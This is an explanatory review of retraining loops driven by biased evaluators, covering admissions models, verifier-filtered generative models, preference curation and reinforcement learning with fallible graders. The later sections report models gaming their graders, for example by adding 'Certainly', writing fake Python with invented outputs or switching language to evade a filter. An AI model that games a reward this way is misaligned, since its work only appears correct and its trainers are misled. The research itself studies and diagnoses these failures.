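Xie and Zhang measure the model's error as the gap between the acceptance rate and the qualified share. Under the convexity conditions, the gap grows from the first year of adaptation if the evaluators are unbiased or overestimate applicants. If they underestimate applicants, the gap either keeps shrinking or shrinks at first and then grows.

Suppose evaluators in the one-grade college call only 20% of people qualified when 50% are, so that b = −0.3, and let N = K. The first threshold is 0.8. After applicants adapt, 40% get in and 52% are qualified, a gap of 12 points. The next refit raises acceptance to 49% and reduces the gap to 3 points. After another refit, the college accepts 53.5%, more than are qualified, and acceptance eventually settles at 58%.

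With correct labels, this college accepts 70% of applicants while 52% are qualified, because it admits everyone who reaches a 50% chance and many applicants stop exactly there. The gap at the target stable point is therefore 18 points, so a small gap does not mean that the model is close to that point. The evaluators' strictness cancels the drift completely when b = −0.18 × N/K, and c then settles at 0. But a college can't arrange this without knowing b, and with 20 model-made labels for every human one, b would have to be −3.6, which is impossible.

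### Drawing labels at random

Xie and Zhang's fix changes how the model labels its N cases. If the model predicts that an applicant has a 60% chance of being qualified, it labels her as qualified with probability 0.6, instead of always labeling her as qualified because 0.6 is above the threshold.

This stops the drift for the same reason that random tagging preserved the share of nurses in Taori and Hashimoto's example. Suppose that half of the people with a certain grade are qualified, but evaluators label 60% of the group as qualified, so the first model predicts 0.6. Random draws, unlike thresholding, then label about 60% as qualified, and the next model also predicts 0.6. Xie and Zhang prove that if the model is flexible enough to match the data, its prediction for every combination of features stays indefinitely at the true probability plus the evaluators' bias. They acknowledge that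 their method can't remove this bias.

Random labels also preserve errors that the evaluators have since corrected. If biased evaluators became unbiased, and the college trained only on the latest year's data with N = 20K, each refit would remove 1/21 of the remaining bias, so halving the bias would take about 14 years.

Taori and Hashimoto's own experiments, in which nobody adapts, show that thresholding does the most damage where the model already exaggerates a pattern in its data. They used photos of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled as women, and the first model predicted "woman" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of new labels, that rate rose to 97%. When people supplied half of the new labels, it still rose to 95%.

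In another of their experiments, half of the images showed dogs, and the classifier initially labelled close to half as dogs. That share rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though the classifier again supplied 80% of the new labels and always chose the most likely one. They also compared two ways of producing text with GPT-2, a small language model. The average number of quotation marks, their measure of repetitiveness, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds when the model searched for the most probable text, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled at random from its more likely words.

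Thresholding can be the better choice when evaluators make random mistakes and most cases are clear. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves that refitting a model on its own yes-or-no labels can improve it under these conditions, and gives an example where accuracy rises from 89% to 97.67%. Suppose 95% of applicants with top grades are qualified, but evaluators flip 30% of labels at random, so only 68% of the recorded labels are positive. Thresholding raises this to 100%, which is closer to the true 95%, while random draws keep it at 68%. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) analyses how best to combine the given labels with the model's own, also assuming that flips are random and independent.

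Thresholding can, however, amplify systematic error. If evaluators label 55% of a group as qualified when only 45% are, thresholding increases the bias from 10 percentage points to 55.

### Two groups that differ only in how evaluators see them

Evaluators may also favour one group. Xie and Zhang cite an experiment in which more than 300 Turkish loan officers were biased against women whose profiles were identical to men's. To study how such bias affects refitting, they consider a college that fits separate models to two groups that have the same features and find it equally hard to improve.

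In the one-grade college, suppose evaluators overestimate everyone's chances in the first group by 0.1 and underestimate them in the second by 0.1. With random labels, the thresholds stay at 0.4 and 0.6. After applicants adapt, 80% of the first group and 60% of the second get in, and this gap is permanent. With thresholded labels and a small K/N, the second group stays behind until the college accepts everyone in both groups.

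Xie and Zhang also consider using random labels for the favoured group and thresholded labels for the other. The other group's acceptance rate then rises and overtakes the favoured group's. They suggest that the college stop refitting when the two rates are closest, which happened in round 5 of one simulation. In the example, however, both thresholds are 0.4 when the rates meet, so the college would treat the groups equally but overestimate both.

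A rule that forces equal acceptance rates every year can also backfire. It lowers the disfavoured group's threshold, so applicants from that group have less reason to improve. Xie and Zhang prove that if applicants know the threshold accurately enough, the group remains behind when measured by the thresholds the college would set without the rule. Without the rule, the group can overtake the other group in some populations.

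*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a related process in language models, where a group that gets worse answers sends fewer queries. The models' preference for the favoured group grew, although performance gaps between groups tended to shrink.

### The simulations

Xie and Zhang's main simulation draws two features from normal distributions, and half of the applicants are qualified before they adapt. Each round adds K = 100 human labels and N = 2,000 model-made labels. The evaluators' estimates of the probability that an applicant is qualified are 0.1 too high in one group and 0.1 too low in the other. On average over 100 runs of 15 rounds, acceptance rose throughout, and the share of applicants who were qualified fell after they first adapted. These data violate the theorem's convexity conditions,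 so the fall can also occur in populations that the theorem does not cover.

They found the same pattern in data based on German Credit, a set of 1,000 credit records, with a bias of 0.06 up or down. They estimated a distribution from the records, generated new applicants from it, and trained the models on 10 of the 19 features. Credit Approval, a set of credit card applications, was a harder test because it violates all the main assumptions. The trends over 50 runs were roughly as predicted but less smooth, and results varied more from run to run.

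Other runs help identify the cause. With no new human labels, acceptance came close to 1 after tens of rounds. When applicants did not adapt, all the rates were much steadier, which suggests that model-made labels cause little drift in these data without adaptation. With random labels, the gap between acceptance and qualification matched the evaluators' bias in direction and roughly in size.

All of this evidence is simulated. Admissions is the running example, but none of the data come from a college, and in every data set the applicants adapt according to a formula.

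### Evaluators in real admissions offices

Xie and Zhang assume that human bias stays fixed, which would be unrealistic if admissions officers deferred to the model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this assumption at a selective American university. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on a model's prediction of whether the applicant would be admitted. The researchers trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different sets of past decisions. The models gave different scores to over 70% of applicants, and officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random for each of 19,545 applications.

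A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the two models disagreed substantially. These officers relied on the model very little. This evidence is unusually direct because the decisions were real and the scores were randomized. The result may not apply where reviewers have less time or expertise, or where, unlike at this university, the score decides who advances. The experiment also didn't compare showing a score with showing none.

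Evaluators who ignore the model can still be biased. A model trained on past admissions decisions learns whom officers admitted. Lee and colleagues argue that admissions has no single correct answer to check those decisions against.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) adds a known bias to real evaluations. The study uses 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers give men an advantage of up to 2.5 points, train models on the altered scores, and use the original scores to judge the applicants whom the models rank highest. This measures the effect of the added bias, but not of any bias already in the officers' scores. The study also covers only one round of training, so it doesn't test what happens when a college refits a model on the model's own labels.

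## Generative models retrained on outputs a biased verifier accepts

Xie and Zhang's college takes most of its labels from its own model, but its cases are real applicants. When a developer retrains a generative model on its own outputs, the model produces the cases too, so it directly shifts its own training data. In each round, the current model generates images, texts or answers, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the developer fits the next model to the accepted ones. The verifier may be a person, a program or another model, and its verdict is the recorded label.

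Without a verifier, repeatedly retraining a model on its own outputs can degrade its quality, a problem called model collapse. Each round adds sampling error, and nothing corrects it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that retraining only on unverified synthetic data cannot improve on the first model, although larger samples limit the loss. For example, if the sample size doubles every round, the paper's bound keeps the error below twice that of the first model.

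*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that filtering synthetic data with a verifier can prevent collapse and even improve the model. In the long run, though, the model converges to the centre of what the verifier accepts, even if the truth lies elsewhere.

### The filter in one dimension

Suppose a model generates numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and refitting changes only the mean. The verifier accepts every number within 1 of its own centre. If the model's mean starts 1 above that centre, the verifier rejects everything above the mean and accepts most of what lies below it. The accepted numbers average 0.28 above the centre, and this becomes the next model's mean. The next two rounds bring the mean to 0.08 and then 0.02 above the centre.

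This calculation does not use the true mean. If the real data also had a mean 1 above the verifier's centre, the first model was exactly right. The verifier accepts 48% of that model's outputs, 66% after one refit and 68% once the model has reached the centre, so the acceptance rate is highest when the model's mean is 1 too low.

A stricter verifier moves the model faster, but to the same place.

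| Verifier accepts within | Factor by which each round shrinks distances near the centre | Rounds to cut the distance to 1% | Share accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 2 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 4 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 18 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 171 | 99.7% |

The factor equals the variance of the accepted numbers when the model generates numbers with a variance of 1. If the interval is narrow, the accepted numbers vary little, so they depend little on the old model's position.

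### Convergence to the verifier's centre

Yi and colleagues prove the result for linear regression, where y is x·θ* plus noise and θ* is the true parameter vector. The verifier has a centre θ_c and accepts a generated pair (x, y) if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The true parameter must lie within radius r of θ_c, and σ_c allows for noise. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. The developer sees only the verdicts, not θ_c or r.

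Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the average squared distance between the model after k rounds, θₖ, and the verifier's centre:

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/nⱼ

The sum runs over rounds j from 0 to k − 1. The model has p parameters, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and nⱼ is the number of accepted examples in each direction of the feature space. The first term vanishes because filtered refitting is a contraction with factor ρ below 1. The second term comes from sampling noise and vanishes if the number of accepted examples grows without limit. If that number stays constant, the model keeps fluctuating around θ_c.

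The recorded stable point is therefore θ_c. A verifier centred on θ* would lead to the target stable point, θ* itself, so the final error equals the verifier's bias. With the verifier that accepts numbers within 2 of its centre, a model that starts at the truth takes on about 23% of this bias in the first round and nearly all of it after 18 rounds. A developer who tested the filter for only one round would underestimate the final error.

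The model also changes gradually when the verifier is unbiased. Yi and colleagues point out that a single round of retraining cannot correct the model, even with unlimited synthetic examples.

They also prove that the filter needs both an upper and a lower limit. If the verifier accepts every number above 0, the model's mean rises from 0 to 0.80, then 1.17, then 1.40, and keeps rising without bound. An image filter that rejects blurry pictures but never oversharpened ones might have a similar effect.

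### Why early rounds can improve the model

The first model has chance errors because the developer fitted it to a limited number of real examples. Retraining pulls the model toward a fixed point, which reduces these errors but adds some of the verifier's bias. In early rounds, the reduction can outweigh the added bias.

In this example, the first model is fitted to 100 real numbers, so its mean is typically off by 0.1 in either direction. The verifier accepts numbers within 2 of a centre that is 0.15 from the true mean. With unlimited synthetic examples, the errors develop roughly as follows.

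| Rounds | Average shift toward the verifier | Standard deviation from chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.0071 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.0072 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.0086 |
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.0105 |
| Limit | 0.150 | 0 | 0.0225 |

The first round removes more than a quarter of the error, but by the fourth the model is worse than the one the developer started with. Retraining forever improves on the first model only if the verifier's centre is closer to the truth than that model typically is. With a verifier bias of 0.05, for instance, the model would end with a squared error of 0.0025, a quarter of the starting value. Even then, the error would dip to about 0.002 before rising to its final level.

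A developer who tracks only the acceptance rate and the size of each update won't see that the model improves, plateaus, and then declines. The acceptance rate rises slightly in every round, even when the model is getting worse. The updates then shrink toward zero, which looks like successful convergence. To detect the decline, the developer would have to compare the model's outputs with real data that the verifier has not filtered.

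### Simulations, handwritten digits and news summaries

In a simulated regression, Yi and colleagues ran 60 rounds of retraining with a verifier whose bias was 1, increasing the number of synthetic examples per round from 100 to 5,500. The model converged to θ_c instead of θ*, and it converged faster with stricter verifiers. With an unbiased verifier, filtered retraining consistently did better than unfiltered retraining.

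Their second experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs. The verifier, a neural network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, kept the 10% of images of each digit that it scored as most likely to be real. They measured quality by FID, which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the retrained generator's best FID was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Without filtering, the images deteriorated severely. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and some eventually made the generator worse.

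These gains depended on training the verifier on far more real images than the generator. When Yi and colleagues trained the first generator on all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved FID. In the earlier runs, the loop had passed information from the verifier's training data to the generator. A developer who can use those data would do better to train the generator on them directly, as the score of 17.56 shows.

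A second measure, the negative ELBO, reflects how improbable real test images are under the model (lower is better). It improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for a model trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic images per round changed the speed of the early gains but led to nearly the same final value. FID kept improving, so a developer who tracked only FID would have missed the reversal. Yi and colleagues explain that their verifier favours realistic-looking images and rejects too many of the kinds that are hard to generate.

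The verifier in the digit experiment keeps 10% of the outputs in every round, whereas the theorem's verifier accepts every output within a fixed distance. Because the experiment's acceptance rate never changes, the developer cannot learn anything from it.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, to summarize news articles, using an eighth of the XSUM data set. In each round, the model summarized the training articles, and a filter kept for retraining the eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with human-written references. Over 15 rounds, the model's score rose and then levelled off, while retraining without the filter brought no meaningful gain.

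This experiment does not test a biased verifier, because the filter and the final test both score summaries by their word overlap with the references. If word overlap is a poor measure of summary quality, the test has the same flaw as the filter and cannot detect it. The model also generated only one summary per article, using the most likely next word at each step, so the filter selected among articles rather than among summaries of the same article. This differs from the mechanism in the theorem.

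*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that in mathematical reasoning, performance first improved and then declined when a reward model filtered the data and the amount of data per round was constant. Increasing the amount each round made the gains last longer, although some models still declined after very extensive training. Either sampling noise or a biased reward model could produce this pattern, and the result does not distinguish between them.

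### Verifiers that check for right answers

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) reaches more optimistic conclusions by assuming a different kind of verifier. Its quality function can determine unambiguously whether an answer is good, as a program can for many arithmetic problems.

1. The model answers each prompt several times, and the developer keeps a good answer if there is one.
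2. Prompts without a good answer go to an outside labeller, who may be wrong most of the time.
3. The developer adds both kinds of answers to the training data, giving the labeller's answers a small fixed total weight, and trains the next model on everything collected so far.

This retraining provably converges to a model that answers almost every prompt well, provided the labeller gets at least some fixed share of any set of prompts right. If that share is 10%, the labeller's answers have a total weight of 0.05, and the model gets enough attempts per prompt, the formula from the proof gives 58 rounds to reach 95% good answers with high probability. Good answers accumulate from round to round and eventually outweigh the labeller's mistakes.

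In the proof, an output counts as "good" if the quality function accepts it. If that function is a set of software tests that some faulty programs pass, the theorem guarantees a model whose programs pass the tests, though some may still be faulty. An outside labeller who is wrong 90% of the time does less lasting harm than a quality function that is consistently wrong about one kind of answer.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, allow the verifier to make mistakes, but study only one round of retraining and yes-or-no labels. In the simplest version of their theorem, the verifier keeps a share φ of correct labels and a share ψ of wrong ones. With unlimited data, the next classifier agrees completely with the best possible one if the generator's error rate is below

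p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

When the generator's error rate is above p*, the model learns the exact opposite of the right answers. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has p* = 0.75. Even if the generator mislabels 70% of cases, 27 correct labels survive out of every 100, against 21 wrong ones, so the model still learns the right answers. Similarly, the bank clerks' symmetric flips left a threshold of 0.5 in place. Yi and colleagues' verifier instead errs in a consistent direction, so its mistakes don't cancel, and the damage grows smoothly with its bias.

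Feng and colleagues trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, and their results show why selection helps. The model's first answer was correct to within 1% for 20% of the matrices, while at least one of its 50 best candidates was correct for 60%. The candidate the model ranked highest was correct for only 19%, so its own ranking was not enough to pick out the correct answers.

They also found that a better model can be a worse verifier. Llama-3 wrote better news summaries than Llama-2, as measured by word overlap with reference summaries. But when Llama-3 selected among Llama-2's summaries, retraining on its choices worked only about as well as retraining on a random selection. Llama-2's own choices worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that are easy to learn. Developers therefore need to test a verifier on outputs from the generator it will judge.

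### Curation by preference

Yi and colleagues' regression assumes that the model adds fresh noise of the same size in every round, so its outputs stay equally varied. If the one-dimensional model also refitted its standard deviation to the accepted numbers, it would fall from 1 to 0.54, 0.46 and then 0.42 over three rounds, even with the model's mean at the verifier's centre.

This loss of variety is central to research on curation by users. Many image generators show several pictures at once, and the one a user picks may end up in later training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that a user picks picture x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r is a fixed reward. They prove that if developers train only on the chosen pictures, the average of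 e^r rises to the highest level available in the first model's outputs, and its variance falls to zero.

Even a weak user preference can nearly eliminate one kind of output. Suppose half of a model's pictures are portraits and half are landscapes, and users prefer the portrait in 52.5% of pairs, a reward difference of 0.1. If users choose from a large number of pictures at a time, each round of retraining multiplies the ratio of portraits to landscapes by e^0.1, or about 1.1. After 50 rounds, over 99% of the pictures are portraits, even though users would still prefer the landscape in nearly half of pairs.

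Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an image classifier in place of users. When they rewarded images according to the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the proportions of the ten classes became more and more unequal over ten rounds, because the reward favoured the classes the classifier recognized most easily. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

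When all users choose honestly, retraining moves the model toward outputs they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds malicious users, whom a rival company might hire to pick images that honest users dislike. The outcome depends on the covariance, across the model's current outputs, between e^r under the honest users' reward r and e^r under the malicious users' reward. The model still converges to what honest users prefer if this covariance is positive. If it is negative, that guarantee fails, and the honest users' average reward may oscillate or fall.

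A minority with strong preferences can determine what the model generates, even if nobody is malicious. Suppose 70% of users prefer portraits by 0.1, while the other 30% prefer landscapes by 0.3. The minority's stronger preference outweighs the majority's numbers, and when there are many pictures to choose from, the model eventually generates only landscapes. Wei and Zhang also show that adding real data is not a sufficient defence when the two rewards conflict.

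Users' preferences may also change in response to the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences drift toward the features of whatever the model currently generates, so the evaluator's error depends on the model. If the training data contains only curated outputs, any item can then be a stable point, where the model generates only that item and users prefer it. The model converges to whichever item has a large enough initial advantage.

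Adding enough fixed reference data leaves a single stable point that the model and its users reach from any start, though the amount needed may be large. The proof's bound on how strongly one round of curation responds to a change in the model is always above 6, so it can guarantee a contraction only if curated outputs make up less than a sixth of the training data. The true limit on their share could be much higher. The reference data also affect where the loop settles, so a biased reference set would lead to a single, biased result.

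### Where the linear proof stops applying

Yi and colleagues' proof uses synthetic inputs that lie along fixed perpendicular directions, which splits the regression into separate one-dimensional problems. The proof doesn't cover random inputs, though their simulations with random inputs gave similar results. It also assumes one true parameter vector. They acknowledge that language may have no single true model, in which case a verifier's bias is no longer a single distance.

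Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyse regression with random inputs and a verifier centred exactly on the truth. Even with this verifier, stricter filtering can make the model worse if the developer updates only some of its parameters and freezes the rest. The error falls and then rises as the filter tightens, because errors in the frozen parameters affect which examples the verifier accepts and a stricter filter leaves fewer examples to learn from. The rule that strictness affects only speed therefore doesn't hold for partial updating, which is a common way to adapt large models.

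The pull toward the verifier's centre also depends on how varied the outputs are. If the one-dimensional model generated numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, a verifier that accepts anything within 1 of its centre would accept almost every output of a model centred 0.7 away, so retraining would barely move the model. Sheen and Zhou prove that when the developer updates all parameters over repeated rounds, the initial error cannot shrink quickly if the acceptance threshold is large compared with the noise. A loose verifier may therefore neither harm nor improve the model much for many rounds, whatever its bias.

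## Language models trained on the judgments of fallible graders

Unlike filtering, reinforcement learning trains on the rejected outputs as well as the accepted ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The updated model then writes new responses, and the cycle can repeat for hundreds of steps. The grader supplies the recorded label, as the verifier did for generative models, and the target label is whether the response is actually good.

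In a common version called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and the update depends on how each answer's score compares with the average for that question. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the update favours the accepted answer over the other three. If all four get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

Each training step produces new answers from the current model, but the same kind of grader scores them. If the grader approves any answer that opens with a certain phrase, scoring more answers won't correct that error, and the new answers may open with the phrase more often.

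The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the model whose own outputs score highest, whereas refittingHas the goal of best fitting data that the previous model produced. In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, the highest-scoring model is the performative optimum, measured here with recorded labels. A model can raise its score by giving better answers or by moving toward answers that the grader overrates. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but the model can still settle at a point where no small change would raise its score.

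### Random, input-tied and exploitable errors

A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. On a standard set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. A language model grading the same kind of problem produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.

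How a grader's errors affect training depends largely on what triggers them. Random errors occur at a rate that depends only on whether the answer is correct, as when a grader flips 10% of its verdicts by chance. Input-tied errors affect particular questions whatever the model writes, for instance because the answer key is wrong. Exploitable errors are triggered by something in the answer that the model can learn to produce. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite language-model graders that can approve a response consisting of a single colon.

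### A question with two possible answers

Suppose a question has a correct answer A and a wrong answer B, and the model gives B with probability p. If the grader accepts A with probability a and B with probability b, the model's average score is

(1 − p)a + pb = a + p(b − a)

This is linear in p, so the model with the highest score always gives A if a is larger and always gives B if b is larger.

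Let B contain a phrase that the grader always accepts, so b = 1. The grader accepts A only 90% of the time because it sometimes misreads the formatting. Always giving A scores 0.9 and always giving B scores 1, so a model trained to maximize its score will settle on B, the wrong answer.

Suppose each update multiplies an answer's odds by e raised to its acceptance rate. The odds of B against A then grow by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1, per update. If the model gives B 1% of the time at first, it gives B 99% of the time after 92 updates. Over those updates, the average score rises from 0.901 to 0.999, but the share of correct verdicts falls from 89% to below 1%, even though the grader's rule has not changed.

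A grader that randomly flips 30% of its verdicts still leads the model to the right answer. It accepts the correct answer, A, 70% of the time and the wrong answer, B, 30% of the time, so A still has the higher score. A model that starts out giving A 1% of the time takes 23 updates to reach 99%, compared with 10 under a perfect grader. With a flip rate of r, the difference between the two scores is 1 − 2r, so random flips slow learning but preserve the ranking as long as r is below one half. At one half the model learns nothing, and above that it learns B.

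If the random false positive and false negative rates differ, the difference in scores is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

The bank clerks' flips shrank differences in risk by the same factor. Unequal error rates could change the outcome at the bank, but they can't here as long as J is positive, because the model compares answers with each other rather than with a fixed threshold.

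Random errors can still make the final model worse. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a standard penalty of strength β, the odds of A end at their starting value times e^(J/β). If the model starts at 50% correct and β is 0.25, it reaches 98% under a perfect grader but 83% when 30% of the grader's judgments are flipped. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that longer training need not close such a gap.

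A grader's exploitable error does no damage unless the model gives an answer that the grader overrates. A model that never gives B never learns that B would score higher, just as a lender with a fixed threshold never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested these effects in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in an otherwise perfect grader. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. At each of 500 steps, a model answered 64 new questions four times each. The grader's rule stayed the same throughout a run. They then tested the models on 500 other questions, graded against the correct answers.

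| Grader's error | Correct answers, Qwen | Correct answers, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
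| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Model before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Comparing the two words shows why exploitable errors differ in their effects. With "Certainly", the model mostly kept its normal reasoning and put the word in front. Once nearly every answer contained it, all answers to a question got the same score, and the model stopped improving. With "python", the model began to write Python-like code and then invented the code's output. For example, it gave −33.054 for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637.

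An untrained model solves about one question in five, so its honest attempts score about 0.2 on average, while any answer containing "python" scores 1. This resembles the two-answer example, except that the model chooses between ways of answering. When the grader accepted "python" answers half the time, the model didn't exploit the error, presumably because honest attempts soon scored better than that. When the grader accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

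Egashira and colleagues then rewarded OLMo for various three-word phrases. They recorded how often each phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were more or less likely to be correct. Answers with "reason step by" and answers with "let me verify" were both slightly less likely than average to be correct. But "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's answers, and rewarding it led the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and it ended with about 2% correct. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model learned to answer correctly without using the phrase, reaching about 89%.

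The grader's initial error rate was therefore a poor guide to the outcome. The grader that accepted near misses soon accepted almost every wrong answer, because the model's errors had become small enough to fall within the accepted range. When the researchers halved that range by allowing errors on only one side of the true result, the grader made fewer mistakes at first, but the resulting model was worse. They suggest that the one-sided rule taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

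By contrast, a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, even though it rejected nearly all correct answers at the start. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo added repetitive English words that misled the language-detection program, and both then learned the arithmetic. A model can often find a way around false negatives like these, but not if the grader rejects every answer to a whole class of questions.

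The same error was harmless when the researchers started with a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions. That model never wrote "python", and training went normally. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same broad pattern as the smaller base models. The experiment gives unusually clear evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled the error and knew the true answers, but arithmetic with one planted rule is much simpler than most real grading.

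### Training with real graders

Graders that nobody has deliberately altered can cause the same collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model grader that tended to approve generic openings to an argument, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another case, researchers ran the same mathematics training with ten different random seeds, and five runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, which the grader accepted.

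Errors tied to the input usually do less damage, because the model can't make them more common. Zhu and Kang, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers the model itself had given. Replacing 10% of the keys lowered average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 1.5 percentage points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. In a separate study of programming, faulty tests raised the training score by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

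Gupta and Joshi use these distinctions to reconcile two papers with apparently opposite titles, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The first covers random flips, while the second covers wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. The evidence that training can tolerate random flips is fairly strong. A Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the grader's verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with correct verdicts.

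The type of error does not explain everything. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of only 30%, where J is 0.4 and the simple theory predicts slower learning. Researchers also disagree about why completely random rewards raised one Qwen mathematics model's test score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, because it could complete over half of them from the first 60% of their text. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used some version of Qwen, so findings about tolerance of bad rewards may not apply equally to other models.

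### Better answers can be harder to grade

A grader may also become less reliable as the answers improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and grade each other's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

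Zhou and colleagues suggest that weaker models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model may overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from that error, producing a convincing wrong answer. If a grader accepts every correct answer, J equals its true negative rate. In the two-answer example, a fall in that rate from 0.68 to 0.17 would therefore make learning four times slower, even if the remaining errors were random.

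The comparison involves two different generators, so it doesn't show one model becoming harder to grade during training. Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that the figures were measured outside reinforcement learning. They also cite more direct evidence from medical questions, where graders checked each response against a list of criteria. Under a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited in error rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend under a strong grader.

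Graders also make more mistakes on hard questions. Zhou and colleagues found that graders often work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are grading. A grader whose own solution is wrong may therefore reject a correct answer. In their experiments, a more capable grader helped most on problems of medium difficulty and made little difference on the hardest ones. Replacing a grader with a larger model may therefore help little on the questions where developers most need it.

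### Evidence that cheap graders can be enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from training on medical, legal and financial questions. Graders checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria, such as whether it told an unconscious patient's companion to call for help. The researchers screened 52 language models, selected 12 as graders, and used them to train Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Three costlier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained models' answers.

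The results for the 8-billion-parameter model on difficult medical questions show why a grader's agreement with these judges is an incomplete guide. The table measures agreement by F1, which combines precision (the share of the grader's approvals that the judges agree with) and recall (the share of the judges' approvals that the grader also makes).

| Training grader | Agreement with judges (F1) | Trained model's score |
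|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| No further training | – | 0.16 |

As a grader, Gemma 4 26B did as well as the larger model in its family. On a sample of medical questions, grading with it cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, so a developer may not need the most expensive grader. But Plesner and colleagues don't know why training with Qwen3 8B, which had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, left the model worse than before training.

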